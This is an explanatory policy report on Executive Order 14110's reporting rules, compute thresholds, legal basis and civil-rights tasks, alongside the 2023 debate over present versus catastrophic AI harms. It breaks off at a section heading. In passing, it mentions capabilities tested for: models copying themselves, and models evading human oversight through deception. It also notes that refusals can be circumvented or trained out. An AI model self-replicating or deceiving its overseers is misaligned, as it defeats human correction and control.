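# Present Harms and Catastrophic Risk in the 2023 US Executive Order on AI and the Bletchley Summit

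## Two accounts of AI danger before autumn 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to US government departments about artificial intelligence (AI). Two days later the British government opened the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park. Officials in both countries had to decide how much attention to give damage that AI systems were already doing, and how much to give disasters that more capable systems might cause. By then they had heard two accounts of the danger, which pointed to different remedies. One came mostly from people who work on civil rights, and the other mostly from people who study or build the most advanced models.

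### The terms

A present harm is damage that AI systems already in use do to people, such as a biased decision, a fraud, a wrongful arrest or a sexual deepfake (a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person). The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* describes a widely used American health care algorithm that picked out patients for early treatment by predicting how much care they would need, based on what their past care had cost. Black patients generally have less access to care, so their past care had cost less than that of white patients who were just as ill. The software therefore ranked them as less needy, which it could do without data on race.

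Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm, for example from AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Biological weapons are the most concrete example. Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that the dangers listed by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, included the use of AI to make bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics.

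Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. In the standard AI example, systems more capable than people act against human intentions, and nobody ever regains control of them.

Framing means presenting a problem so that some of its features, and therefore some remedies, stand out. Officials who agree on every fact of a case can still write different policies because they frame it differently. Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice and uses it to get money out of her parents. An official who frames this as fraud will turn to consumer protection law and the police, while one who frames it as a sign of what the newest models can do will want those models tested before release.

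### Three distinctions that people merged

In 2023 people often contrasted "current" harms, which they assumed were small and certain, with "future" harms, which they assumed were enormous and speculative. But a harm's timing, size and certainty are separate questions, and the answer to one does not determine the others.

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. The framework describes AI risks as long-term or short-term, likely or unlikely, systemic or localized, and high or low in impact. It lists timing and likelihood separately and does not suggest that a long-term risk must also be unlikely.

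AI-assisted cyberattacks show why the separation matters. In 2023, a criminal could already ask a chatbot to write a convincing email to trick someone into giving up a password. That harm is present, well understood and usually small. But a model that helps attackers find flaws in software could also help them attack a power grid, and the damage might be catastrophic. The two cases differ in the target, the attacker's skill and how much the model adds to that skill, rather than in when they could happen.

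Election deepfakes cross the categories in another way, because the danger was already present but its worst outcome was both large and uncertain. The tools for faking a recording of a candidate existed in 2023. One recording may fool only a few thousand people, but those people could decide a close election, and it would be very hard to establish afterward whether the recording had changed the result.

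Well-documented harms can also be large. The White House catalog that covers the health algorithm also covers a model, used at more than 500 universities, for predicting which students would drop out. The model rated Black students as high-risk up to four times as often as otherwise similar white students. Each score affected one student, but the software scored students across a large part of American higher education.

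Part of the disagreement is about how to calculate risk. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, and then a tiny chance of an immense loss can outweigh a certain but modest one. This is much of the case for worrying about extinction. The obvious objection is that the product is only as reliable as the probability used, and nobody has a measured probability for an event without precedent. NIST also cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. "Speculative" is therefore a fair description of what people knew about AI extinction in 2023, but it does not mean that extinction was unlikely.

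### The civil rights line

The best-known US policy document on present harms is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (Nelson, 2022), delivered at the launch, described parents whom police had jailed after facial recognition tools misidentified them, and patients whom a biased algorithm had kept from an organ transplant. The Blueprint sets out five principles: systems should be safe and effective; they should not discriminate; they should protect people's data; people should know when an automated system affects them and why it reached its result; and, where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and reach a human who can fix a mistake.

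The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services, such as credit, housing or medical care. It applies regardless of how advanced a system is, and notes that the same harms occur with less sophisticated tools. A crude scoring program that decides who gets a loan is therefore covered. Because the Blueprint focuses on effects on people, its remedies are testing for disparities before and during use, public reporting of the results, and a willingness to withdraw a system that fails.

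*About this Document*, a legal notice from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes the Blueprint as a white paper that is not US government policy and does not require compliance. The Blueprint also does not limit lawful police, intelligence or national security activity, which is a considerable exception because wrongful arrest is one of the leading examples of harm from AI.

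NIST's framework followed in January 2023. Congress had called for it in a 2020 statute, but its use is voluntary. It divides an institution's work into four functions, which are to govern (assign responsibility), map (find the risks in context), measure, and manage. Fairness, "with harmful bias managed", is one of seven characteristics that NIST expects of a trustworthy system, along with others such as safety, security and privacy. The framework is broader than the Blueprint and covers harms ranging from those to a single person to those to the planet. NIST declined to prescribe how much risk is too much, which weakens the framework as a safeguard. Where no law or industry rule sets a limit, a company chooses its own tolerance and uses the framework to manage risk to that level.

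In February 2023, within five months of the advisory Blueprint, Biden put part of it into a presidential directive. The White House's *Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14091, directed federal agencies to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity". Its definition of algorithmic discrimination is nearly the same as the Blueprint's, but adds limited English proficiency to the list of protected traits. But agencies had only to "consider opportunities" to consult their civil rights offices about AI and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. That October, Biden signed Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its civil rights passage cites the Blueprint, the NIST framework and Order 14091 as steps to build on.

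### The line on the most capable models

The other account reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. On March 22, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Some early ones were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

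One paragraph of the letter begins with propaganda and the automation of jobs, then moves to the question people remember, about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories also wanted watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm that AI causes, independent audits, and public tracking of large pools of computing power. Several of those measures would help fraud victims at least as much as they would guard against a runaway system.

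As evidence that AI poses "profound risks", the letter cites several works, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed it "Shmitchell"). The paper is about the harms of ever-larger language models, including the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and the four did not want it used this way. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and asserted priorities that suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Reuters article, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, also identifies Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor to the institute. Bender and Gebru criticized the letter on Twitter, and on March 31 all four issued a joint response.

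Mitchell's complaint is stronger against the letter's main remedy than against its list of worries. The signatories did mention immediate harms, but a halt to training beyond GPT-4 would have done nothing about hiring filters or face recognition systems already in use. Mitchell also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, which was a real problem for a proposal that depended on the phrase. Her reply contains an early form of the displacement claim that civil society groups later made against the Bletchley summit, that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms.

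On May 30, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its more than 350 signatories (Goudarzi, 2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed.

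The sentence names no remedy, which is presumably one reason so many people with conflicting interests could sign it. But its comparison of AI to nuclear war suggests treaties and international bodies, and Hendrycks likewise called in the press release for the level of effort that the world had put into nuclear risk. The release also says that harms already felt around the world must be addressed, but the sentence itself, which was what most people read, doesn't mention them.

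The British government committed money to this concern in April 2023, when it announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a team to work on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The team's first brief had as much to do with British industry as with danger. In June ministers appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently argued in print for slowing the race toward "God-like AI". In September they renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce.

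### The July 2023 company commitments

By midsummer one document included both accounts. On July 21 Biden hosted seven companies, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives in full.

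The mixture is plainest in the promise on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. The companies agreed to give significant attention to five matters:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting flaws in software
- what a model can do once it has tools, including control of physical systems
- whether a model can copy itself
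- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Other promises covered protecting unreleased models from theft, marking AI-generated audio and images, reporting publicly on fairness as well as dangerous capabilities, and researching bias and privacy.

The companies' commitments covered both kinds of concern, but not quite equally. Promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. The companies therefore promised to test their next chatbots for bias, but not the systems in Nelson's speech, which select patients and match faces. The promise on societal research has no such limit, but a company can "prioritize research" in many ways, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had failed to. Readers also picked out the dangers they already cared about. When the Center for AI Safety praised the deal in *Leading AI Companies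 Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, it summarized the dangers for testing as "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on", without naming bias, which was also on the list.

The document contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. The White House called the commitments a first step and said that managing the risks would take new laws, rules and enforcement. Congress had passed no such laws when Biden signed the order in October.

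### What a president can do by order

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to officials who work under the president. It can have the force of law only if its authority comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither source authorized it.

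A president can do a good deal with powers that Congress has delegated. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to prioritize national defense contracts. Donald Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic, and Biden used it in Order 14110 to place demands on developers of the largest models. A president can also tell agencies how to use AI and where to direct their existing enforcement powers. This approach suits present harms fairly well, since fraud and discrimination are already illegal in many settings.

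A president cannot appropriate money, or create a general licensing system for AI developers unless a statute allows it. The White House wrote several such limits into Order 14110. The order excludes independent regulatory agencies from its definition of an agency, makes its instructions subject to existing law and funding from Congress, and gives no one a right to sue the government for failing to carry them out. Congress can make an order's contents permanent by passing them as a statute. Otherwise, as Richards notes, a later president can generally revoke the order.

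## What Executive Order 14110 required on frontier models

Biden's order runs to almost 20,000 words. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 deliverables, most of them tasks for government departments. Section 4 covers safety and security, and Section 4.2 placed requirements directly on the companies that build the most capable models.

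### Which models the order covered

The order's legal term for these models is "dual-use foundation model". Under Section 3(k), such a model has four features:

- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data (such as the next word) without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It applies across a wide range of contexts.
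- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The White House gave three examples of the danger. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might help to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

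Evasion of control is the closest the order comes to what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. The definition lists it as another capability a model might have, alongside writing malicious code. Section 4 never mentions extinction, the subject of the Center for AI Safety's statement in May.

Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. A chatbot that could explain how to make a pathogen still qualifies if its developer has trained it to refuse. This is sensible, because users find ways around refusals, and anyone who obtains a copy of the model may be able to train the refusals out of it.

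The definition in Section 3(k) excludes most of the systems behind the present harms that civil rights advocates had described. A face-matching tool or a hospital's risk score has one narrow purpose and usually far fewer parameters than the definition requires. Section 3(k) covers models based on what they can do, whereas the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered systems based on their effects on people.

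### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or had shown an intent to. The companies had to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis" about three matters:

- **Training.** Companies had to report current and planned work to train or produce a model, and how they protected that work against sophisticated attackers.
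- **Model weights.** These are the parameters of the finished model, and a thief who copies them can run it. Companies had to say who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- **Red-team results.** Companies had to report how the model performed in tests based on guidance from NIST, and what they had done to fix the problems.

Until NIST wrote that guidance, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. That list closely follows the one in the July 2023 company commitments but leaves out bias and discrimination. The order's general definition of red-teaming does mention discriminatory outputs, so NIST could have added bias in its guidance. In the meantime, a company could comply fully with Section 4.2 without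 reporting anything about bias.

Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2 imposed a duty to inform. It did not require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model, and it set no level of danger at which a company had to stop. It is less clear whether it required anyone to run tests. Twenty state attorneys general, in a letter that Chilson quotes, read it as requiring companies "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations". The text required companies to report results from "relevant" testing but did not directly order them to test, and the interim wording covered only tests that a company had chosen to run.

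The order also required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The White House based this requirement on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over foreign hacking.

### Counting operations

The order used computing power to decide who had to report, until the Commerce Department could write its own technical conditions. It did so because a developer knows roughly how much computing a model's training will take before it begins, but nobody can predict with confidence at that stage whether the model will be good at designing pathogens.

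An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Most training uses floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form of scientific notation, like writing 0.00314 as 314 × 10⁻⁵ but normally with powers of two. The order also counts operations on whole numbers, so a developer could not avoid the rule by switching to integer arithmetic. Commerce later proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that multiplying two numbers and adding a third should count as two operations.

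A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

Take xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese model of 2023 that learned from protein sequences instead of text. It has 100 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the same figure. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing power behind AI.)

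The order set three interim thresholds:

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | more than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | more than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |

The smallest cluster that an owner had to report could train a reportable model in about a month. At its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, the cluster would perform the 10²⁶ operations that made a general model reportable in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. No real training run reaches that maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% utilization, the run would take about 29 days. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs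 at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialized model can become useful to a weapon maker at a much smaller scale. xTrimoPGLM-100B already exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six, and Epoch AI found more than a dozen other biological models within a factor of ten of the threshold.

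But the word "primarily" left a gap. A general model trained with 10²⁵ operations could be trained on all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in public databases, and they would still be a minority of its data. It would be under the general threshold and exempt from the biological one, although it might match or outperform a smaller, purely biological model that did have to report. A model trained only on proteins also hardly fits Section 3(k)'s phrase "broad data", yet the lower threshold is plainly meant for models of that kind.

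### Which models crossed the line

No publicly known general model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order. Developers of the largest models rarely publish this number, so the figures below are Epoch AI's estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Multiple of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
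| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Announced December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 |

As late as September 2024, Commerce wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The first model known to have crossed the general threshold was Grok-3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It came out in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order, so the threshold never applied to a publicly known finished model. It still had some effect because companies also had to report planned training.

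Leading developers now commonly train models above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. No complete count for 2026 exists. The largest training run Epoch AI had recorded as of September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest known AI data center then had the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, roughly seven times the order's cluster threshold. At 40% utilization it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

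A fixed threshold therefore catches more models every year, and the order told Commerce to update it regularly. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing power as the measure in Commerce's draft reporting rule. Some later evidence supports the objection, since better training methods can make up for a model's smaller size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

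Training compute correlates with test scores, and a company can calculate the compute before training starts. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies to question, though a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. The order doesn't say which provision of the act it relies on, which matters because the act contains very different powers. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other customers. Title III lets him fund new production capacity. Section 705, in Title VII, lets him demand information from any person where it is "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

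At a House hearing in March 2024, a lawmaker asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?", according to the House record. The oversight committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, testified against the order. He argued that the Defense Production Act exists to spur production for defense, while Section 4.2 of the order would mainly produce paperwork. Officials mostly use section 705 of the act to find out where industry needs more capacity, he said, and there was no shortage of AI. He also argued that making rules for an industry is the job of Congress, which had dozens of AI bills before it, and that the act is an emergency power, while the order identified no emergency and set no end date.

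Commerce gave its defense in the Federal Register that September, relying on section 705. It argued that makers of aircraft, radar and security software already build AI into their products, and that dual-use foundation models could improve those products further. Other countries are doing the same, so American defense suppliers will need such models to keep up. The government therefore has to know who is developing them and whether it should encourage more development. It also has to know how reliable the models are, because a failure in military equipment can kill people, and how well their owners guard them against sabotage. Finally, it has to prepare the defense industry for enemies who use such models to develop weapons, which was Commerce's justification for collecting red-team results.

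Chilson's point about emergencies is the weakest. As Mehra (2025) notes in *Executive Orders on AI*, the act's statement of policy refers to meeting defense requirements in peacetime as well as in emergencies. Mehra still thinks that Biden exceeded the law. Mehra concedes that the wording of section 705 would give a president significant discretion to require reports from AI developers, but objects that this discretion extends only to the act's purposes and that the order rested on "vague concerns about ethical development, transparency, and algorithmic bias".

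That description fits the order's opening sections better than Section 4.2, which refers to national defense and critical infrastructure and requires no test of bias. Mehra also expects courts would defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how Biden justified the reports rather than their contents.

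The objection to open-ended reporting is harder to answer. Industry studies normally end, but Section 4.2 required reporting indefinitely. Commerce replied that AI was changing so fast that the government needed "an ongoing assessment", which is plausible but stretches the usual meaning of "industry study". No court ruled on this before the order was revoked on January 20, 2025.

The choice of law also limited what Biden could require. A defense statute can plausibly justify asking companies about bioweapons and stolen model weights, but it would be a very weak basis for making them report on biased hiring software. Critics were already attacking the order for mentioning such harms at all. The order therefore treated catastrophic risk and present harms differently partly because of the powers Congress had already given the president.

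The reporting rule came to look mild in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, judged that Hegseth probably meant Title I, which is far more coercive than the information-gathering power that Republicans had called overreach when Biden used it. Biden's use of the act also made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all.

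### Testing, DNA, open weights and labels

The rest of Section 4 mostly assigns work to agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, add a companion on generative AI to its risk framework, and begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had the same deadline to plan its own testing tools. At a minimum, the tools had to check whether a model's outputs could create nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or endanger critical infrastructure and energy security. They also had to work on "near-term extrapolations" of AI, meaning models somewhat better than existing ones.

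The order's most practical measure against biological weapons is screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which has little to do with AI models. Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to make it, and one way to start is to order custom DNA from a company that synthesizes it. Under screening, the company checks each order against a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Section 4.4 gave the White House science office 180 days to write standards for this. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy only from suppliers that follow the standards. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this as a new regulation for federally funded biological research.

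Screening works regardless of which model a designer used, if any. But the funding condition covers only people who take federal money, so a privately funded buyer could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen. After the order's revocation, Executive Order 14292 renewed the condition, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

Section 4.6 of the order required the Commerce Department to consult the public on models with openly published weights and send the president a report with recommendations within 270 days. Publishing weights online lets researchers and small companies study and adapt a model, but it also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards. The section placed no restriction on publishing weights, though technologists and investors warned in an open letter, which Chilson cites, that the order threatened open-source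 software.

Section 4.5, on synthetic content, addressed both present harms and catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on methods for tracing the origin of images and recordings, labeling AI content (for example with watermarks) and detecting it. The report also had to cover ways to prevent AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance would follow, including rules for how federal agencies label and authenticate their own publications, but private companies did not have to label anything.

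The same label could help a father recognize that the voice asking for money is not his daughter's, and help the public recognize that a video of the president announcing an attack is fake. It does much less for a woman whose face someone has put into pornography, because the image harms her even when every viewer knows it is fake, so the work on preventing such images matters more for her. Labels also depend on the maker of the tool, and a criminal can pick one that adds none. Without labels, though, people can no longer rely on their eyes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in December 2026, American adults recognized images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

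## What the order required on discrimination, fraud, work and government use

Section 1 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, lists the harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause. Fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation come first, followed by harm to workers, weaker competition and, last, risks to national security. From this list alone, a reader would expect the order to be mostly about present harms.

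Section 2 has a different sequence. The first of its eight principles for federal agencies is that AI must be safe and secure, with particular attention to biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Workers come third, civil rights fourth, consumers fifth and privacy sixth. The civil rights principle has some of the strongest language in the order: the administration "cannot--and will not--tolerate" the use of AI against people who already lack equal opportunity. But the principles don't assign tasks to anyone, and agencies had to follow them only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

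The largest group of tasks promotes AI development rather than addressing present harms or catastrophic risk. *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 requirements in the order. The tracker published with it lists 36 of them under Section 5, on innovation and competition. They include faster visas for AI experts, a pilot program to give researchers computing power, and guidance on patents for inventions made with AI. A good part of the order was industrial policy, which a comparison of present harms and catastrophic risk leaves out.

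### Who had to produce what

Most of the work on present harms is in Sections 6 to 10. These were the main tasks:

| Section | Who had to act | What they had to produce | Deadline after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, workers | Council of Economic Advisers | Report on AI's effects on the labor market | 180 days |
| 6, workers | Labor | Report on help for displaced workers, and principles for employers | 180 days |
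| 7, civil rights | Justice | Meeting of the heads of federal civil rights offices | 90 days |
| 7, civil rights | Justice | Report on AI in the criminal justice system | 365 days |
| 7, civil rights | Health and Human Services | Plan for automated systems in public benefits | 180 days |
| 7, civil rights | Agriculture | Guidance on automated systems in its benefit programs | 180 days |
| 7, civil rights | Labor | Guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors | 365 days |
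| 7, civil rights | Housing and Urban Development | Guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements | 180 days |
| 8, consumers | Health and Human Services | Task force, then a strategic plan | 90 days, then up to 365 more |
| 8, consumers | Health and Human Services | Program to track clinical errors involving AI | 365 days |
| 8, consumers | Transportation | Instructions to advisory committees to advise on safe use of AI | 90 days |
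| 8, consumers | Education | Guidance and a toolkit for education leaders | 365 days |
| 9, privacy | Office of Management and Budget | Request for public comment on privacy assessments | 180 days |
| 9, privacy | NIST | Guidelines on a privacy technique for statistics | 365 days |
| 10, government use | Office of Management and Budget | Guidance on agencies' own AI, with required safeguards | 150 days |

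The 180-day deadline fell on April 27, 2024, and the 365-day deadline on October 29, 2024. None of these documents would by itself create a new legal duty for a private company.

### Work

The Department of Labor had to report on whether existing programs, such as unemployment insurance, could cope with job losses from AI, and set out options for new legislation. Its principles for employers had to cover job losses, pay, health and safety, and the data that employers collect about their staff. Biden told the department to consult unions and workers where it thought this appropriate. Employers did not have to follow the principles, and other agencies then only had to "consider" encouraging employers to adopt them through federal programs.

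The order required the Department of Labor to issue guidance making clear that the Fair Labor Standards Act still applies to employers who use software to monitor their workers. The act requires employers to pay covered workers for the hours they work. Monitoring software might log a call-center worker as idle while she reads a customer's file, and her employer might then dock those minutes from her pay. The guidance gives her no new right, but she can cite it to her employer. The White House set no deadline for the guidance.

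Section 2 of the order promised workers "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining", but Section 6 does not require employers to tell workers about monitoring software or bargain over it.

### Policing, public benefits and hiring

Alondra Nelson's speech mentioned wrongful arrests that followed false face matches. To address such arrests, Section 7 required only a report from the Attorney General, due in a year. The report had to cover AI in bail, sentencing, parole, prison management, police surveillance, forensic analysis and crime prediction, and recommend safeguards and "appropriate use limits". The instruction does not name face recognition, although the technology would come under surveillance or forensics.

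Section 7 set no interim limit on local police, who make most American arrests, partly because a president does not command them. But it also set none on federal investigators, whom the president does command. Its instruction to prevent discrimination in federal programs expressly excluded agencies' civil and criminal enforcement powers.

The provisions on public benefits are more concrete. States run many federally funded programs, and some states use software to decide who qualifies. The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan to promote notifying recipients about such software, checking regularly for unjust denials, and allowing appeals to human reviewers. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees food benefits, had to issue guidance that would identify when people can appeal to a human and make it possible to audit the logic behind an individual decision.

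Suppose a state's software cuts off a family's food benefits because it matched them to a stranger's income. The family can already ask for a hearing, and an audit would let them find out there why the software made the match. This is often the hardest thing to learn, and they would learn it this way only if the state followed the guidance.

The order required the Department of Labor to explain how nondiscrimination duties apply to federal contractors that use AI in hiring. Contractors employ many people, but the instruction did not cover employers without federal contracts.

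### A case: tenant screening

Tenant screening shows how the order was meant to help people. A landlord buys a report on a woman applying for an apartment from a screening company, whose software combines criminal, eviction and credit records into a score or a recommendation. The landlord then turns her down.

This could have gone wrong in two ways, each covered by a different law. One is that the record belongs to someone else with the same name. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a landlord who rejects her because of the report to tell her so and name the company that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute the error, and the company normally has 30 days to investigate.

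Even if the record is accurate, the screening rule might be unfair. Some landlords refuse anyone who has ever faced an eviction case, even a case the tenant won. If that rule excludes Black applicants at a much higher rate than others, and the landlord has no adequate reason for it, it may violate the Fair Housing Act. The applicant can complain to the Department of Housing and Urban Development or sue the landlord.

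All of these rights existed before October 2023. The order gave the housing department 180 days to issue guidance on how tenant screening with criminal, eviction and credit data can break these laws. It encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees screening companies, to do the same. Such guidance would give the woman a clearer argument, because a landlord's lawyer could no longer easily claim that nobody knew how a 1968 law applied to a software score. A cautious screening company might also change its product before anyone sued.

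She would not gain a faster investigation, money for a lawyer or a right to see how the software weighed her records. Guidance explains a law but does not amend it, so a court could disagree with the department's reading. Stanford HAI records that the bureau issued advice on background checks in January 2024 and that the housing department announced its guidance that May.

### Patients, students and personal data

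Section 8 assigned more work to the Department of Health and Human Services than to any other department. The department's strategic plan had to cover, among other things, monitoring AI in health care for discrimination, including in models that hospitals already used. The department also had to set up a program with voluntary patient safety organizations to record clinical errors caused by AI, including harm from bias.

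The monitoring was probably the more useful of the two for a case like the health care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. A patient whom the software ranks too low is never offered the extra care, and neither she nor her doctor has any reason to suspect a mistake, so there is no incident to report. Someone has to compare the scores of whole groups to find the error.

The order gave the Department of Education a year to write guidance on safe and nondiscriminatory uses of AI, with a toolkit that covered human review of AI decisions. The toolkit did not require universities to change how they used software to predict dropouts.

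Section 9, on privacy, deals mostly with data the government holds. Agencies buy personal information, including from data brokers, which is a concern because they can sometimes buy location records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, only to identify these purchases and review agencies' procedures for them. It set no deadline for this work and exempted purchases for national security.

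NIST's task was narrower and more technical. It had to help agencies judge whether a system really provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what published statistics can reveal about any one person. An agency usually achieves this by adding random noise to its figures. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results. The method M has differential privacy at level ε if

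P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, including your record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so someone who sees the result learns very little about you. With ε = 10, it can make a result up to about 22,000 times more likely, and the guarantee is close to worthless. A vendor could call a product differentially private at either setting, so guidelines for telling the two apart were worth having. They would not stop a company from openly collecting and selling personal data, and limits on that would largely have to come from Congress.

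### The government's own AI

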